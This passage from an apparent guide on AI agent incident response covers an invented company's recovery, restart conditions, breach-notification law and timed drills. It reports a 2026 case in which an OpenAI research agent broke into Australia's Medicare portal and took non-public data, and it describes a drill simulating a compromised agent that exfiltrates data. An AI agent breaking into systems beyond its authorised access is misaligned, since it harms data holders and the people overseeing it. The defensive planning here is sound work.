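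Once a month, the fictional company restores a backup to an isolated system. A clerk opens 20 invoices, checks the supplier totals against a saved report and posts a trial entry. The company wants the ledger back within four hours. In the first test, the backup is sound, but copying the data takes three hours and checking it takes two, so the company misses its target. It can prepare the checks in advance, or accept a five-hour target and plan the clerks' work around it.

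### Whom to tell, and how soon

The company first calls the bank, which may still be able to hold a payment. It then tells the suppliers whose money or data the agent handled, and considers its legal duties.

#### The Medicare portal

Notice of a breach can take months to reach the right people. On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The federal government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

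Documents that the government later tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises, show where the time went:

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it, by August 12 | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | At least 29 days |
| From the email's arrival to someone at the agency dealing with it | Almost 36 hours |
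| From the email's arrival to the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learning of it | Nine days |

OpenAI sent the email to an address for security tips from the public. The agency's staff found it during a daily check of the inbox and took several more days to confirm the weakness. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

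Most of the delay came before the email, so a better-run inbox would have saved only days. The case still suggests three changes for the invented company. Its 45-day limit on stored prompts is shorter than the 54 days OpenAI may have needed to record the breach, so the company extends the limit to 90 days for agents with payment authority. The same two staff keep access. The company also asks its vendors to report incidents by phone as well as to a monitored address. When it has to warn someone else, the person responsible keeps calling until a named employee confirms receipt.

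#### Duties of a company that uses an agent

Australia plans to make AI companies notify the government of incidents quickly, and to introduce the legislation in 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) describes a related proposal for a criminal offence that would apply to a company responsible for developing a harmful model. These plans mainly concern developers. A company that connects a bought model to its accounts already has other duties in the EU and the United States, most of which apply whether or not AI was involved:

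| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | The organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, usually the company running the agent | Notice to the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk |
| EU NIS2 directive, through national laws | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, such as energy and health | An early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and a fuller notice within 72 |
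| EU AI Act | Companies that use high-risk systems, for example to screen job applicants | Notice of serious incidents to the system's provider and the authorities, from December 2027 at the earliest |
| US state breach laws | Businesses that hold certain personal data about a state's residents | Notice to the people affected, with deadlines that vary by state |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission rules | Companies with shares listed in the United States | Public disclosure within four business days of deciding that a cybersecurity incident is material |

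The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and California's SB 53 places a similar duty on developers of frontier models. A company does not take on either duty merely by using such a model.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline for reporting data breaches to 96 hours and limiting it to high-risk breaches. A company should check which version applies when it writes its plan, and ask a lawyer about rules for its industry.

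In the invented incident, the agent sent a sole trader's address to another business. The GDPR's definition of a breach includes accidental disclosure, so this can count as a breach even without an attacker. If the company falls under the GDPR, it might reasonably decide that disclosing one business address creates little risk, and record the breach without notifying the authority. US state breach laws usually cover more sensitive details, such as a name together with a Social Security number.

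The answer would change if the notice had contained bank details for hundreds of sole traders. If the company found that email at four on Thursday, the 72 hours would end at four on Sunday. The company therefore gives its data protection officer a weekend phone number for the authority and a draft notification. The first notification can be incomplete because the GDPR allows a company to add details later.

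### Conditions for restarting

OpenAI recommends documenting, before any incident, what an agent needs to resume operation. Without written conditions, the growing backlog tends to decide the matter. The invented company requires all five of these:

| Condition | Evidence after this incident (invented) |
|---|---|
| Cause found | On the test platform, the wrong payment goes through under the new rules and stops when engineers put the supplier check back |
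| Fix tested | The agent repeats the 31 wrong jobs ten times each with no wrong payment, then passes the designed cases and the full replay |
| Records reconciled | The ledger, the bank's list and the action record agree for all 1,050 invoices, or a named clerk is handling the exception |
| Lower limits | The agent returns to the first live stage, with up to 20 payments a day of at most $500 |
| Named approver | The finance director signs the restart. The engineers who wrote and fixed the rules cannot |

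The missing check explains the wrong payments but not why they continued for three days. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend Causal Analysis using System Theory, which looks for causes in how the parts of a system work together. In this case, no test included two suppliers with similar names, the engineer who approved the rules saw only a summary of the changes, and a clerk checked only ten payments a day. With 31 bad jobs among 1,050, a random sample of ten has about a 26% chance of including at least one. The company adds the missing test and shows approvers the exact rules that changed. It also has clerks check 50 payments on each of the first three days after a rule change, which raises the daily chance to about 78%.

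Sometimes nobody can reproduce the fault because the agent behaves differently when it receives the same email again. The company can still restart the agent if it adds a limit that blocks the harmful effect whatever the cause. If it cannot, clerks continue to perform the action.

The agent can resume work in stages. From Friday, it could match invoices and prepare drafts with read-only credentials, while the payment tool stays off until the finance director signs off. The security officer issues new credentials, since someone may have a copy of the old ones. The gate repeats its checks on each held workflow before releasing it, as it does after an outage.

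### A timed drill

The agencies advise companies to test their procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromised agent. OpenAI wants companies to run drills before giving an agent broad autonomy, including one for a compromised capability and one for an attempted transfer of sensitive data.

The invented company holds its drill on the test platform but sends the alert to the real on-call phones, without warning the people who carry them. A script simulates the agent. It makes 12 wrong changes, schedules a payment for an hour later and sends a file of fake bank details to an outside address. A tester holds a copy of the agent's token and keeps trying to use it. A clerk legitimately edits one of the 12 records before the repair begins.

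| Measured from the alert | Target | First drill (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks halted | 5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| The tester's token refused by every system | 10 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Triggers off and the scheduled payment held | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Evidence copied | 45 minutes | 40 minutes |
| All 12 wrong changes found | 2 hours | 11 found |
| Decision on whom to notify | 4 hours | 3 hours |
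| Records repaired and the clerk's edit preserved | 1 working day | 1 working day |

The token worked for 35 minutes because the security officer's list of systems left out the ledger, which accepts a separate credential. The missing change was to a due date, which a workflow had altered after the agent edited a supplier's terms. The company adds the ledger to the list and the workflow to the agent's inventory entry, then repeats those two parts of the drill a week later.

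A deputy should lead every second drill, because an incident may happen while the usual person is on holiday. If the team still can't meet a time target after several attempts, the company uses the measured time in its exposure estimate and lowers the payment limits until it could bear the estimated loss.
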